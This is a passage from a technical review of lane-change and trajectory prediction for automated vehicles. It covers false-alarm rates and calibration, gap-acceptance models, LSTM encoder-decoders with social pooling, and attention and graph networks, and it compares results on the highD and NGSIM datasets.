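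The labels may be part of the problem. Lane numbers on ramps do not run in order, so Shi and colleagues labelled lane changes in exiD as left or right using the car's sideways speed over a tenth of a second at the start of the drift, when that speed is small. An automated vehicle needs to know the direction because a lane change in only one direction would bring the other car into its lane.

The ramp study's results look better than they would be on the road, for two reasons. First, each forecast took about one second to compute, which uses a quarter of a 4 s warning and all of a 1 s warning. Second, the most influential input for every class was the vehicle's own $x$-coordinate. If that coordinate is fixed to the recording site, the network can learn where people cross the line on that ramp, which is useless on other ramps. Abouras and Elias describe an 80:20 split of the data but do not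 mention holding out a site for testing.

### LSTM, CNN and Transformer on the same data

De Cristofaro and colleagues compared three networks on highD: an LSTM, a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the time series, and a Transformer, which weighs all the time steps against one another. They balanced the number of lane-keeping and lane-change samples, and chose each sample's time before the crossing at random, up to a maximum set between 3 and 6 s. With 2 s of history, accuracy fell as follows.

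| Network | Lane change within 3 s | Within 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.4% | 78.5% |
| CNN | 97.0% | 81.4% |
| Transformer | 96.7% | 83.9% |

The Transformer did best in most settings, though the CNN had the highest single score, 97.5%. The LSTM was at a disadvantage because its two layers had only two units each, while the Transformer represented every time step with 128 numbers. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer one design over another.

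The prediction horizon mattered much more than the choice of network. The Transformer missed 3.9% of lane changes when predicting up to 3 s ahead and 16.1% when predicting up to 6 s ahead. If the 6 s version did as well as the 3 s version on the nearer half of its cases, it missed about 28% of the lane changes that were 3 to 6 s away. De Cristofaro and colleagues saw performance start to drop between 2 and 3 s before the crossing, whatever maximum horizon they had trained for. The example car begins to drift visibly at about that time, so the network probably detects most lane changes from their first sideways movement.

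It still found most of the earlier ones, presumably from the traffic around the car. Right lane changes were harder to predict than left ones at long horizons. De Cristofaro and colleagues suggest that differences in duration or in traffic density between lanes may explain this, but they did not test either explanation.

### From a good classifier to frequent false alarms

As the example of Abouras and Elias's model showed, a smaller share of alarms is correct when lane changes are as rare as they are on real roads. Let $\pi$ be the share of moments that precede a lane change, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of lane-keeping moments that set off an alarm. Then

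$$P=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

De Cristofaro and colleagues' Transformer raised an alarm in 44 of 1,651 lane-keeping cases and missed 67 of 1,714 lane changes, so its false-alarm rate $f$ is 2.7% and its recall $r$ is 96.1%. In this balanced test, 97% of its alarms were correct. In highD, the ratio of lane-keeping moments to left changes to right changes is roughly 81:1:1 at a 3 s horizon, so 241 of every 10,000 moments would precede a lane change. With the same $f$ and $r$, the network would detect 232 of them and raise 260 false alarms, so only 47% of its alarms would be correct.

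If an automated vehicle ran this classifier every three seconds on one car in each neighbouring lane, and reacted only to predicted moves into its own lane, it would get about 31 false alarms an hour. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.26%, a tenth of its present value. Some of the false alarms would only be early, because the car crosses just after the three seconds end, but the network's output doesn't distinguish these from the rest.

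One remedy is to wait for several frames to agree. Kılınç and colleagues update the probabilities at each frame from the ones before:

$$P(I_t\mid O_{1:t})\;\propto\;P(O_t\mid I_t)\sum_{I_{t-1}}P(I_t\mid I_{t-1})\,P(I_{t-1}\mid O_{1:t-1})$$

Here $O_t$ is the set of inputs at frame $t$, and $O_{1:t}$ is all inputs up to and including that frame. The term $P(I_t\mid I_{t-1})$ comes from the recordings and is high when the class stays the same, so a single noisy frame seldom flips the prediction. The drawback is that the formula treats successive frames as independent evidence, although frames 0.04 s apart are nearly identical. If one frame favours a lane change by two to one, ten copies of it favour a lane change by about a thousand to one. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption holds only approximately, and they then correct the probabilities using data set aside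 for that purpose.

### Braking for nothing against missing a cut-in

Whether 31 false alarms an hour are too many depends on what the vehicle does about them and on the cost of a miss. If needless braking costs $C_f$ and a missed cut-in costs $C_m$, the vehicle should brake when the probability of a lane change exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 4.8%. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the cases given a probability of 5% end in a lane change. A network trained on balanced classes is badly calibrated. When it outputs 90%, the odds of a lane change are nine to one if half of all moments precede one. At the highD rate, the odds are about 0.22 to one, a probability of 18%.

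The ranking of two models can also reverse when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. At 3 s on highD, the September trees had an F1 of about 0.82 for lane changes. If their precision and recall were equal, they would produce about 44 misses and 44 false alarms in 10,000 moments, compared with 9 misses and 260 false alarms for the Transformer. The trees have the better F1, but the Transformer is the better choice if a miss is worse than about six false alarms. This threshold is only a rough guide because the two teams used different test data and defined the start of a lane change differently.

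De Cristofaro and colleagues recommend a longer horizon where safety matters most because, they argue, an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre does not necessarily affect safety. Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2023), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, warn that other drivers do not expect an automated vehicle to be so cautious and may run into the back of it. Their concern seems right for hard braking on a busy motorway, but it applies much less to easing off the accelerator, which is a sufficient response to an early, uncertain alarm.

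Schumann and colleagues define a critical moment as the last one at which the automated vehicle can still avoid a collision by braking safely, even if the other driver behaves as badly as possible. A wrong prediction does little harm well before this moment, because the vehicle can wait for more evidence. Close to it, a false alarm causes harsh braking and a miss may cause a crash.

### How drivers accept or reject a gap

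When another driver wants to move in ahead of the automated vehicle, the vehicle has to predict whether that driver will take the gap or wait. Traffic researchers studied this decision long before they had neural networks. The oldest idea is the critical gap, the shortest gap a driver will accept. It cannot be observed directly, but a driver who rejects gaps of 2 s and 3 s and then accepts one of 5 s has a critical gap between 3 and 5 s, provided that it stayed constant.

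It rarely does, so researchers replace the sharp limit with a probability. In the logit form,

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U}},\qquad U=\beta_0+\beta_1 g+\dots$$

where $g$ is the size of the gap and the remaining terms hold other influences, such as speed or waiting time. The critical gap is now the one that drivers accept half the time. If $U=2(g-3)$ with $g$ in seconds, drivers accept 12% of 2 s gaps, 50% of 3 s gaps and 88% of 4 s gaps. *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) fitted a slope of 2.02 to people crossing a road, close to the slope in this example, and predicted 92% of their decisions correctly.

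The MOBIL rule, which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, uses accelerations instead of gap sizes. A driver changes lanes if the gain in acceleration exceeds a politeness factor times the braking imposed on others, and if the new follower would not have to brake too hard. The rule describes when a lane change is attractive and safe, but drivers pass up many changes that meet both conditions. *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) used an AI agent to revise the rule and raised recall on highD from 0.59 to 0.97. The F1 was at most 0.714, though, so no more than about 57% of the predicted lane changes took place.

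Cognitive models describe how the decision forms over time. In an evidence-accumulation model, the driver's leaning $x$ starts near zero and changes according to

$$dx=\alpha\,(g(t)-\theta)\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

where $g(t)$ is the gap at that moment, $\theta$ plays the part of the critical gap, $\alpha$ sets how fast evidence builds up, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. The driver accepts the gap when $x$ reaches an upper limit and rejects it when $x$ reaches a lower one. A gap well above $\theta$ produces a quick acceptance, while one near $\theta$ produces a slow and unpredictable decision. A logit model has nothing to say about that delay, which matters to a vehicle that is running out of time to brake. Researchers have fitted such models to pedestrians and to left turns, and *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) extends the cognitive approach to overtaking.

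### The gap-acceptance benchmark

Schumann and colleagues built a framework to test gap-acceptance models against trajectory predictors. They compared six models: logistic regression, a random forest, a deep belief network, the LSTM-based trajectory network Trajectron++, the Transformer-based trajectory network AgentFormer, and a combination of these five. The data covered left lane changes in the highD dataset, traffic at a German roundabout, and left turns in a driving simulator. For a trajectory network, the framework calculates the share of predicted paths that enter ahead of the automated vehicle.

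Some drivers stay in their lane because they never wanted to leave it, not because they rejected a gap. For lane changes, the team therefore made a second, restricted set of highD cases, in which the driver either changed lanes after the vehicle standing in for the automated one had passed, or braked behind a slower car instead of changing lanes.

The main score was AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen accepted gap as more likely to be accepted than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In all 16 lane-change comparisons, the best AUC came from a model that predicts only the decision, not the trajectory. The lane-change forecasts had to reach about 10 s ahead, against less than 4 s in the other settings, which gives small errors in a predicted path more time to add up. AgentFormer did consistently worse than Trajectron++, despite having ten times as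 many parameters. *Smooth-Trajectron++* (2023) later tried to improve Trajectron++ with steadier attention, but brought no consistent gain on the highD gaps.

Logistic regression was the best decision-only model in all 16 comparisons with a random test set, but in only 2 of 16 when Schumann and colleagues put the most unusual behaviour in the test set, such as drivers accepting very small gaps or rejecting very large ones. A smooth curve fitted to typical drivers predicts their behaviour well but provides no basis for predicting unusual behaviour.

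The benchmark also tested predictions at the critical moment by lowering each model's threshold until the model missed no accepted gap in the test set, then counting the rejected gaps it still identified. Each rejected gap identified lets the vehicle avoid braking needlessly. On the unusual cases, no model did substantially better than chance on both datasets. This is the benchmark's most worrying result, but it presumably comes from the roundabout and the left turns. Drivers in highD accepted gaps only with large safety margins, so the recordings contain almost no late, tight cut-ins.

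Cognitive theory might help with predicting unusual drivers, because it restricts a model to behaviour that a person could plausibly show. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Commotions, a model that simulates drivers who perceive each other imperfectly, estimate what the other would prefer, and change their acceleration only once enough evidence favours it. On test sets of unusual behaviour, Commotions predicted decisions significantly better than logistic regression in six of eight comparisons, and was never significantly worse. It did not beat Trajectron++ in any of the eight comparisons and did worse in two, although Trajectron++ had the advantage of two-dimensional positions.

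Commotions did better on average displacement error, with 1.08 m at the roundabout against 1.43 m for Trajectron++. This result depends partly on Trajectron++, because Commotions supplied the probability and timing of each decision and the framework used copies of Trajectron++ to generate the paths. None of the three datasets contained lane changes. Commotions also handles only two vehicles, whereas a driver moving into a gap on a motorway has to watch the leader in the current lane, the leader in the new lane and the car behind.

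## Recurrent (LSTM) models

A driver who moves into a gap responds to several vehicles, so a model that forecasts the driver's path has to combine several tracks. For years researchers mostly did this with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a track one moment at a time and carries a summary from each moment to the next. Researchers still use a 2018 LSTM model as a baseline, and several models from 2025 contain LSTMs.

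### The LSTM cell

The summary consists of two lists of numbers, a memory $\mathbf{c}$ and an output $\mathbf{h}$. At each time step the cell takes in a new measurement $\mathbf{u}_t$, such as a vehicle's position, along with its own previous output. In the notation of Park, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Prediction of Vehicle Trajectory via LSTM Encoder-Decoder Architecture*, slightly simplified and rearranged, the update is

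$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{f}_t&=\sigma(W_f\mathbf{u}_t+V_f\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{b}_f)\\
\mathbf{i}_t&=\sigma(W_i\mathbf{u}_t+V_i\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{b}_i)\\
\mathbf{o}_t&=\sigma(W_o\mathbf{u}_t+V_o\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{b}_o)\\
\mathbf{g}_t&=\tanh(W_g\mathbf{u}_t+V_g\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{b}_g)\\
\mathbf{c}_t&=\mathbf{g}_t\odot\mathbf{i}_t+\mathbf{c}_{t-1}\odot\mathbf{f}_t\\
\mathbf{h}_t&=\mathbf{o}_t\odot\tanh(\mathbf{c}_t)
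\end{aligned}$$

Training determines the weights $W$ and $V$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The first three lines calculate the gates, and the fourth calculates the new information $\mathbf{g}$ that may enter the memory. The forget gate $\mathbf{f}$ sets how much of each old memory value to keep, the input gate $\mathbf{i}$ sets how much new information to add, and the output gate $\mathbf{o}$ sets how much of the memory to pass on. Suppose one memory value tracks a car's sideways drift. If its forget gate stays at 0.9, 21% of the value remains after 15 steps (3 s at five steps a second). At 0.99, 86% remains. The cell recalculates its gates at every step, so it can hold a value through steady driving and clear it once the car has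 settled in a new lane.

### From a past track to a future one

Park and colleagues forecast trajectories with two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder, in a design that comes from machine translation. The encoder processes 3 s of measurements and summarises them in its final memory. The decoder starts from that memory and predicts the first future position. It then takes each prediction as its next input, updates its memory and predicts the following position, until it reaches the end of the horizon.

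The decoder predicts a cell on a grid map instead of exact coordinates. The map has 36 by 21 cells, each 5 m long and 0.875 m wide. Rounding to the centre of a cell can by itself shift the predicted position by up to 2.5 m along the road and 0.44 m across it.

Errors accumulate when the decoder's predictions are fed back in as inputs. If every 0.2 s step falls 2 cm short sideways, the forecast is 50 cm short after 5 s. The error can grow faster than this, because the decoder usually receives the true previous position in training but its own slightly wrong prediction in use. After a few steps, its inputs are unlike any in the training data.

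*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposes training on a mix of true previous values and the network's own predictions. Its speech-recognition experiments show how misleading a test on true inputs can be. One network, whose share of true values fell from 90% to 50% during training, had an error rate of 19.8% when tested with true previous values and 42.0% when tested on its own output. For a second network, whose share fell from 25% to zero, the error rates were 34.3% and 34.5%. *Less is More* (2025) uses the same method to train a model that predicts waypoints for driving.

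Park and colleagues used two other remedies. They predicted a position every 0.2 s instead of every 0.1 s, which halves the number of steps in which errors can build up. They also used beam search, which keeps the ten most probable paths at each step instead of only the best one. A path with an unlikely first step can therefore still become the most probable later, but the method does not ensure that the ten paths include both a lane change and staying in lane.

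### Convolutional social pooling

The encoder-decoder described so far handles one vehicle at a time. Deo and Trivedi's 2018 model, usually called CS-LSTM, also uses the tracks of neighbouring vehicles. An LSTM encoder condenses the last 3 s of the target vehicle's track into 64 numbers, and the same encoder, with the same weights, does this for each neighbour. Each of the 64 numbers therefore has the same meaning for every vehicle.

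The model then lays a grid of 13 rows and 3 columns around the target. Each column is a lane, and each row is 15 feet (4.6 m) long, about the length of a car. It writes each neighbour's 64 numbers into the cell that neighbour occupies and leaves empty cells at zero.

Next, two convolutional layers slide small filters over the grid. Each filter uses the same weights everywhere, so what it learns about a car in one cell also applies to a car in another. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each small patch, which makes the result less sensitive to a car's exact cell. Social LSTM, an earlier design for pedestrians, connects each cell to the next layer through separate weights, so it learns nothing about a cell that stayed empty in training.

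Deo and Trivedi tested this difference. They removed every case with a vehicle in an odd-numbered cell of the target's lane from the training data, and every case with one in an even-numbered cell from the test data. The older design's error rose almost to that of an LSTM that ignores neighbouring vehicles, while the error with convolutional pooling rose less.

The fixed grid leaves out any fast new follower beyond its 27 m range, and any vehicle two lanes away that is heading for the same gap. It also records positions imprecisely. A car that moves slightly across a cell boundary shifts by a whole row in the grid, and pooling reduces the precision further. This matters because a driver's choice to enter a gap can depend on a few metres.

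### Six manoeuvres and one loss

The model combines its summaries of the neighbourhood and the target's own motion, then calculates one set of probabilities for direction (left, right or keep lane) and another for whether the driver brakes. Braking means that the average speed over the next 5 s falls below 80% of the present speed. The model multiplies the two sets to get the probabilities of the six manoeuvres, so a 30% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of braking give a 6% chance of doing both. This assumes that the two choices are independent in any given traffic situation, which is doubtful, since a driver behind a slow lorry may brake because the next lane is blocked.

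The decoder runs once for each manoeuvre, with a code for that manoeuvre added to its input. For each of 25 future steps it gives a bivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over positions on the road. Five numbers describe it: the mean position along and across the road, the spread in each direction, and the correlation between the two. With these Gaussians, the mixture formula given earlier becomes, for step $k$,

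$$P(\mathbf{y}^{(t+k)}\mid\mathbf{X})=\sum_{i=1}^{6}P(m_i\mid\mathbf{X})\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mathbf{y}^{(t+k)};\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(k)},\Sigma_i^{(k)}\right)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(k)}$ is the mean position under manoeuvre $m_i$ and $\Sigma_i^{(k)}$ holds its spreads and correlation.

The natural way to train such a model is to raise the probability that the whole mixture gives to the path the vehicle took. Deo and Trivedi train only on the manoeuvre that occurred, $m_{\text{true}}$, with the loss

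$$L=-\log P(\mathbf{Y}\mid m_{\text{true}},\mathbf{X})-\log P(m_{\text{true}}\mid\mathbf{X})$$

The training loss uses only the path forecast for the recorded manoeuvre, because each recording shows where the vehicle went under one manoeuvre, not where it would have gone under the other five. The first term of the loss corrects that path forecast, and the second corrects the manoeuvre probabilities. If the loss used the whole mixture of forecasts, the model could lower it on a recorded lane change by widening the lane-keeping forecast to cover the next lane, and the manoeuvre labels would lose their meaning. Because each path forecast learns only from examples of its own manoeuvre, the model has few examples from which to learn a rare combination such as braking while moving right.

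### The 2018 results on NGSIM

Deo and Trivedi compared seven models on the US motorway recordings. The table gives the RMSE in metres for five of them.

| Model | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.73 | 3.13 | 6.68 |
| LSTM without neighbours | 0.68 | 2.91 | 6.27 |
| LSTM, older social pooling | 0.65 | 2.16 | 4.55 |
| LSTM, convolutional pooling | 0.61 | 2.09 | 4.37 |
| The same with six manoeuvres | 0.62 | 2.13 | 4.52 |

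An LSTM given only the target's own track reduces the 5 s error by just 6% compared with a constant-velocity model. Adding information about neighbours cuts the error by a further 30%, and the older form of pooling achieves nine tenths of that gain. The information about neighbours therefore matters far more than how it is combined. In *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Hasan, Solernou and colleagues (2021) later found almost no difference between pooling methods on NGSIM, with errors of 3.83 to 3.87 m at 5 s.

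How much neighbouring vehicles help prediction depends on the traffic. In *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added neighbouring vehicles to an LSTM's input and used a convolutional network to process them. The error at 5 s fell from 5.44 to 3.83 m on NGSIM but only from 3.43 to 3.42 m on highD. This is probably because a car's speed depends heavily on the car in front in the congested NGSIM traffic, while drivers on the German motorways in highD are freer to hold their own speed.

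Part of the gain may also come from the indirect information that neighbours' positions give about where the target vehicle is in its lane, rather than from how drivers react to one another. Deo and Trivedi measure positions from the target vehicle's present location, so its own track shows how it has moved but not its position in the lane. In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction of Connected Vehicles using CNN-LSTM Networks* (2020), an LSTM without neighbours barely detected upcoming lane changes and could not determine whether a lane change was complete. Models with neighbours could determine this from the vehicle's sideways distance to the others. An empty road has no neighbours to measure from, so a model of this kind needs the lane lines as a separate input.

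The manoeuvre version has the higher RMSE of the two convolutional models but a better negative log-likelihood (4.22 against 4.51 at 5 s), so its forecasts gave more probability to what happened. The rankings differ because averaging over possible outcomes can lower RMSE. If a car is equally likely to stay in its lane or to move 3.5 m into the next, a forecast halfway between is always 1.75 m wrong, so its RMSE is 1.75 m. A forecast of either outcome is exactly right half the time and 3.5 m wrong otherwise, so its RMSE is 2.47 m. The halfway forecast has the lower RMSE, although it puts the car on the lane line, where it will almost certainly not be.

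The average can also be dangerous. Deo and Trivedi give the example of a driver who will accelerate to overtake a slower vehicle on either the left or the right. The average of the two manoeuvres is to accelerate straight ahead, towards the slower vehicle. With the six-manoeuvre model, a planner can check its own path against each alternative. The planner loses that advantage if it uses only the most probable manoeuvre, as the RMSE calculation does.

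### Larger errors in lane changes

Lane changes are rare, so the overall error mostly reflects lane keeping. Hasan and colleagues reported the error for each manoeuvre separately. With convolutional pooling, the RMSE at 5 s was 3.72 m for vehicles keeping their lane, 4.18 m for those merging from a slip road, 5.88 m for moves to the left and 7.76 m for moves to the right. The overall RMSE was 3.87 m, about half the error for moves to the right.

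One LSTM model replaced the grid with each neighbour's distance and direction from the target and the speed at which that distance changes. Combined with manoeuvre recognition, this cut the error to 6.74 m for moves to the right and 5.69 m for moves to the left. The overall error fell by only 0.12 m, so comparing only overall scores would have hidden most of the improvement on lane changes, where it matters for planning.

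### Attention, driving style and vehicle dynamics

Many later models keep the encoder-decoder and add attention, which gives each input a weight that the network recalculates as it runs. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with Lane Stream Attention-Based LSTMs and Road Geometry Linearization* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses one encoder for each of three lanes and a fourth for the target vehicle. At each future time step, the network scores the four encoder outputs, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and passes the weighted sum of the outputs to the decoder. On highD, this reduced the RMSE at 5 s from 1.26 to 0.88 m.

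The inputs make that result look somewhat better than it should. The team added indicator signals to the data and switched them on in 60% of the recorded lane changes used for training, so the signals were derived from the outcome the model had to predict. However, most of the gain was in predicting position along the road, where indicators should help least. In the same tests, adding convolutional pooling to a basic encoder-decoder raised the error from 1.48 to 1.99 m. A pooling grid may add little when the input already contains the distances and relative speeds of the nearest vehicles.

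Training on straight motorways also limits such a model. On simulated city streets with bends and junctions, Yu and colleagues' network had a lateral error of 6.26 m at 4 s. Measuring positions along the lane's centreline reduced this error to 0.19 m.

*MALS-Net* (Hasan and Huang, 2023) applies attention across vehicles and across time steps in both its encoder and decoder, partly to limit accumulating errors. But more attention does not always improve a model. In *Exploring Transformer-Augmented LSTM for Temporal and Spatial Feature Learning in Trajectory Prediction*, Raskoti and Li (2024) added Transformer layers to an LSTM that already used attention, and the error at 1 s rose by about half. When they reran the original LSTM, its error was also more than twice the published value, and they could not explain the difference.

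Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Double-Layer LSTM Model Based on Driving Style and Adaptive Grid*, account for the driver's style and report lower errors than earlier models on NGSIM. They calculate the share of the past 12 s that a driver spent braking or changing lanes, and call the driver conservative up to 0.12, general up to 0.24 and aggressive above that. A driver who brakes for three seconds behind a queue scores 0.25 and is labelled aggressive, so the label partly reflects the traffic. Twelve seconds of history is also hard to obtain. The median highD track lasts 13.6 s, which would leave less than two seconds to predict.

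A decoder that outputs positions can draw paths that no car could follow. Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn (2025), in *X-TRACK*, have the decoder predict acceleration $a$ and yaw rate $\dot\psi$ (how fast the car turns) instead. A fixed formula then updates the speed and heading,

$$v_{t+\Delta t}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \psi_{t+\Delta t}=\psi_t+\dot\psi_t\,\Delta t$$

and calculates the positions from them. The model limits acceleration to 9 m/s² and yaw rate to 71° per second. The second limit does little on a motorway, since turning at that rate at 30 m/s would take a sideways acceleration of 37 m/s², nearly four times gravity. Smoothness comes mainly from the formula, which lets speed and heading change only gradually.

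On highD, this layer cut the average displacement error from 1.14 to 0.56 m. On NGSIM, the error rose from 1.99 to 2.11 m, which Chugh and colleagues attribute to faulty accelerations in that dataset. They also used xLSTM, a newer LSTM cell, but it contributed much less. With ordinary LSTM cells and the same layer, the error on highD was 0.65 m.

The loss function used by Yu and colleagues counts squared sideways errors twice, while the one used by Chugh and colleagues gives squared errors along the road 40 times the weight of sideways ones. Chugh and colleagues chose this weighting because it produced the best results, presumably because errors along the road make up most of the total. But it is the wrong emphasis for planning that depends on which lane a car will be in.

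### Recurrent and newer models in 2025 and 2026

Chugh and colleagues retrained all the models they compared on the same data, which had equal shares of left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping. The table shows the RMSE in metres at 5 s for some of these models.

| Model | Type | highD | NGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-LSTM (2018) | LSTM with pooling | 6.52 | 7.66 |
| MHA-LSTM | LSTM with attention | 6.06 | 7.11 |
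| iNATran | Transformer | 4.95 | 7.03 |
| GFTNNv2 | Graph network | 2.69 | 6.30 |
| GSTAN | Graph network with Transformer | 3.09 | 5.90 |
| X-TRACK | xLSTM with dynamics layer | 2.16 | 6.67 |

The 2018 model's error on highD is three times that of X-TRACK, but on NGSIM the best newer model is only 23% better than the 2018 model. The NGSIM results are less certain because balancing the manoeuvres left just 1,634 examples for training and 471 for testing.

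The same model's error varies widely between papers. On NGSIM at 5 s, convolutional pooling had an error of 3.87 m in Hasan and colleagues' tests, 4.37 m in the original paper and 7.66 m here, where two thirds of the cases are lane changes and the training set is small. Comparing a new model's score with an old one copied from another paper is therefore a poor way to judge which model is better.

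Some newer models extend the 2018 design instead of replacing it. CiT, the model in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, keeps the LSTMs, the pooling and the six manoeuvres, and lowers the published NGSIM error at 5 s from 4.53 to 3.23 m. It also takes the automated vehicle's future path as an input, so a planner can compare how other drivers would respond to different plans. In the tests, Zhao and colleagues took this path from the recording, at one position per second. The recorded path already contains the driver's reactions to the vehicle being predicted, so it gives the model some information about that vehicle's future motion that a planner's untested candidate path would not.

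Rankings also differ with the task. In *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention*, the strongest baseline on NGSIM was GRIP++, a graph model, while CS-LSTM was the strongest in Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison on lane changes after crashes.

A model's advantage over others can disappear on unfamiliar roads. In *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on NGSIM, without adapting them, in simulated city traffic around emergency vehicles. CS-LSTM had an average displacement error of 3.05 m over 5 s, against 4.59 m for the newer STDAN and 7.08 m for BAT, which beats CS-LSTM by 0.9 m on NGSIM. A constant-velocity forecast had an error of 1.44 m, and no learned model did better on average, including newer ones trained on city driving. The test covers only seven simulated episodes, and city junctions are very different from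 the Californian motorways in NGSIM. But automated vehicles also meet roads missing from their training data. Running a constant-velocity forecast alongside the network would take almost no computation and could expose errors of this size.

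## Transformer, graph and language models

An LSTM stores what it retains from a vehicle's track in a memory that it updates at every time step. A Transformer can use all time steps and vehicles at once, and calculates how much weight to give each. Many graph networks also use this kind of calculation, called attention, as do the language models that some researchers now train to predict lane changes.

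### Scaled dot-product attention

Suppose a network already describes each vehicle $j$ by a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}_j$. Attention multiplies each list by three learned matrices:

$$\mathbf{q}_i=W_q\mathbf{x}_i,\qquad \mathbf{k}_j=W_k\mathbf{x}_j,\qquad \mathbf{v}_j=W_v\mathbf{x}_j$$

The query $\mathbf{q}_i$ encodes which properties of other vehicles matter to vehicle $i$. The key $\mathbf{k}_j$ encodes how strongly vehicle $j$ has those properties, and the value $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the information that vehicle $j$ contributes. The dot product of the query and key gives a score, which is high when the two match.

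Longer lists produce larger scores. If the $d$ entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, each product has variance 1 and their sum has variance $d$. With $d=64$, scores of 8 or −8 would be ordinary, and the next step would give nearly all the weight to one vehicle. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance back to 1:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \mathbf{z}_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$$

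The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and the output $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the weighted average of the values.

A car is stuck behind a slow lorry and has an open lane to its left. Let $d=2$, and suppose the first entry of a key stands for "slow vehicle ahead" and the second for "closing from behind in the target lane". (The entries in a trained network rarely have such a clear meaning.) The car's query is $(1,2)$, and each value is a single number, positive if it favours changing lanes.

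| Neighbour | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old leader | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 18% | +2 |
| New leader | (0.5, 0) | 0.35 | 6% | +1 |
| New follower | (0, 2) | 2.83 | 75% | −1 |

The output is −0.32, which counts against the lane change. If the new follower drops back and its key becomes $(0,0.5)$, its weight falls to 27% and the output rises to +1.01. The old leader's weight grows from 18% to 54%, although the lorry is driving as before.

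A Transformer runs several such calculations in parallel, called heads, and stacks them in layers.

### Attention over time, vehicles and the map

The same formula works on any items described by lists of numbers. In attention over time, the items are successive moments of one track. A brief sideways movement two seconds ago can then affect the output directly, without passing through a chain of memory updates. The formula does not depend on the order of the items, so the network adds a time code to each one.

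Attention over vehicles relates different vehicles at the same moment. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Discovered Intention-aware Transformer for Multi-modal Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, add a term $b_{ij}$ to each attention score. A small network calculates this term from the differences in position, speed and heading between the two vehicles. These differences are signed, so a car closing in from behind can get a different weight from one pulling away.

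Some models attend over time and vehicles at once. With seven vehicles and 30 time steps, they score 44,100 pairs among 210 items. Attending first over time within each track, and then over vehicles at each time step, reduces this to 7,770 pairs.

Liu and colleagues predict eight paths from the target vehicle's own track and, unusually, use attention over vehicles only to estimate the probability of each path. A fast follower in the new lane can therefore make a lane change less likely, but the model can predict a later lane change only if one of the eight paths already has one. The team trained the model on three recordings from Chinese expressways and tested it on a fourth, with 5 s of history and a 5 s horizon. Including neighbours cut the RMSE from 6.22 to 5.91 m. A version with a single path had an error of 22.25 m, over three times what Deo and Trivedi measured for constant velocity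 on NGSIM. That version probably failed to train properly, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of having eight paths.

When a model applies attention to a map, the items are pieces of road. *A Structure-Aware Lane Graph Transformer Model for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) describes two influential ways to represent them. VectorNet puts vehicles and lanes into one graph, while LaneGCN makes each lane segment a node and records which segments connect. Maps matter most for mandatory lane changes. Liu and colleagues point out that their model does not take road borders as input, so it cannot learn that a car on a slip road will merge because the slip road ends a few hundred metres ahead.

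### Graph attention and relative speed

A graph network restricts attention to chosen pairs of vehicles and can store information about each pair. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, from July 2026, connects two vehicles if they are in the same or adjacent lanes and less than 100 m apart. The connection, called an edge, carries the gap along the road, the sideways offset, the relative speed in both directions, the lane relation and an approximate time to collision. With $\mathbf{h}_i$ for the description of a vehicle and $\mathbf{g}_{ij}$ for that of an edge, the score and weight are

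$$e_{ij}=\mathbf{a}^{\top}\left[W_q\mathbf{h}_i\,\Vert\,W_k\mathbf{h}_j\,\Vert\,W_e\mathbf{g}_{ij}\right],\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(e_{ij}))}{\sum_m\exp(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(e_{im}))}$$

The sign $\Vert$ means joining lists end to end, $\mathbf{a}$ is a learned list of weights, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged.

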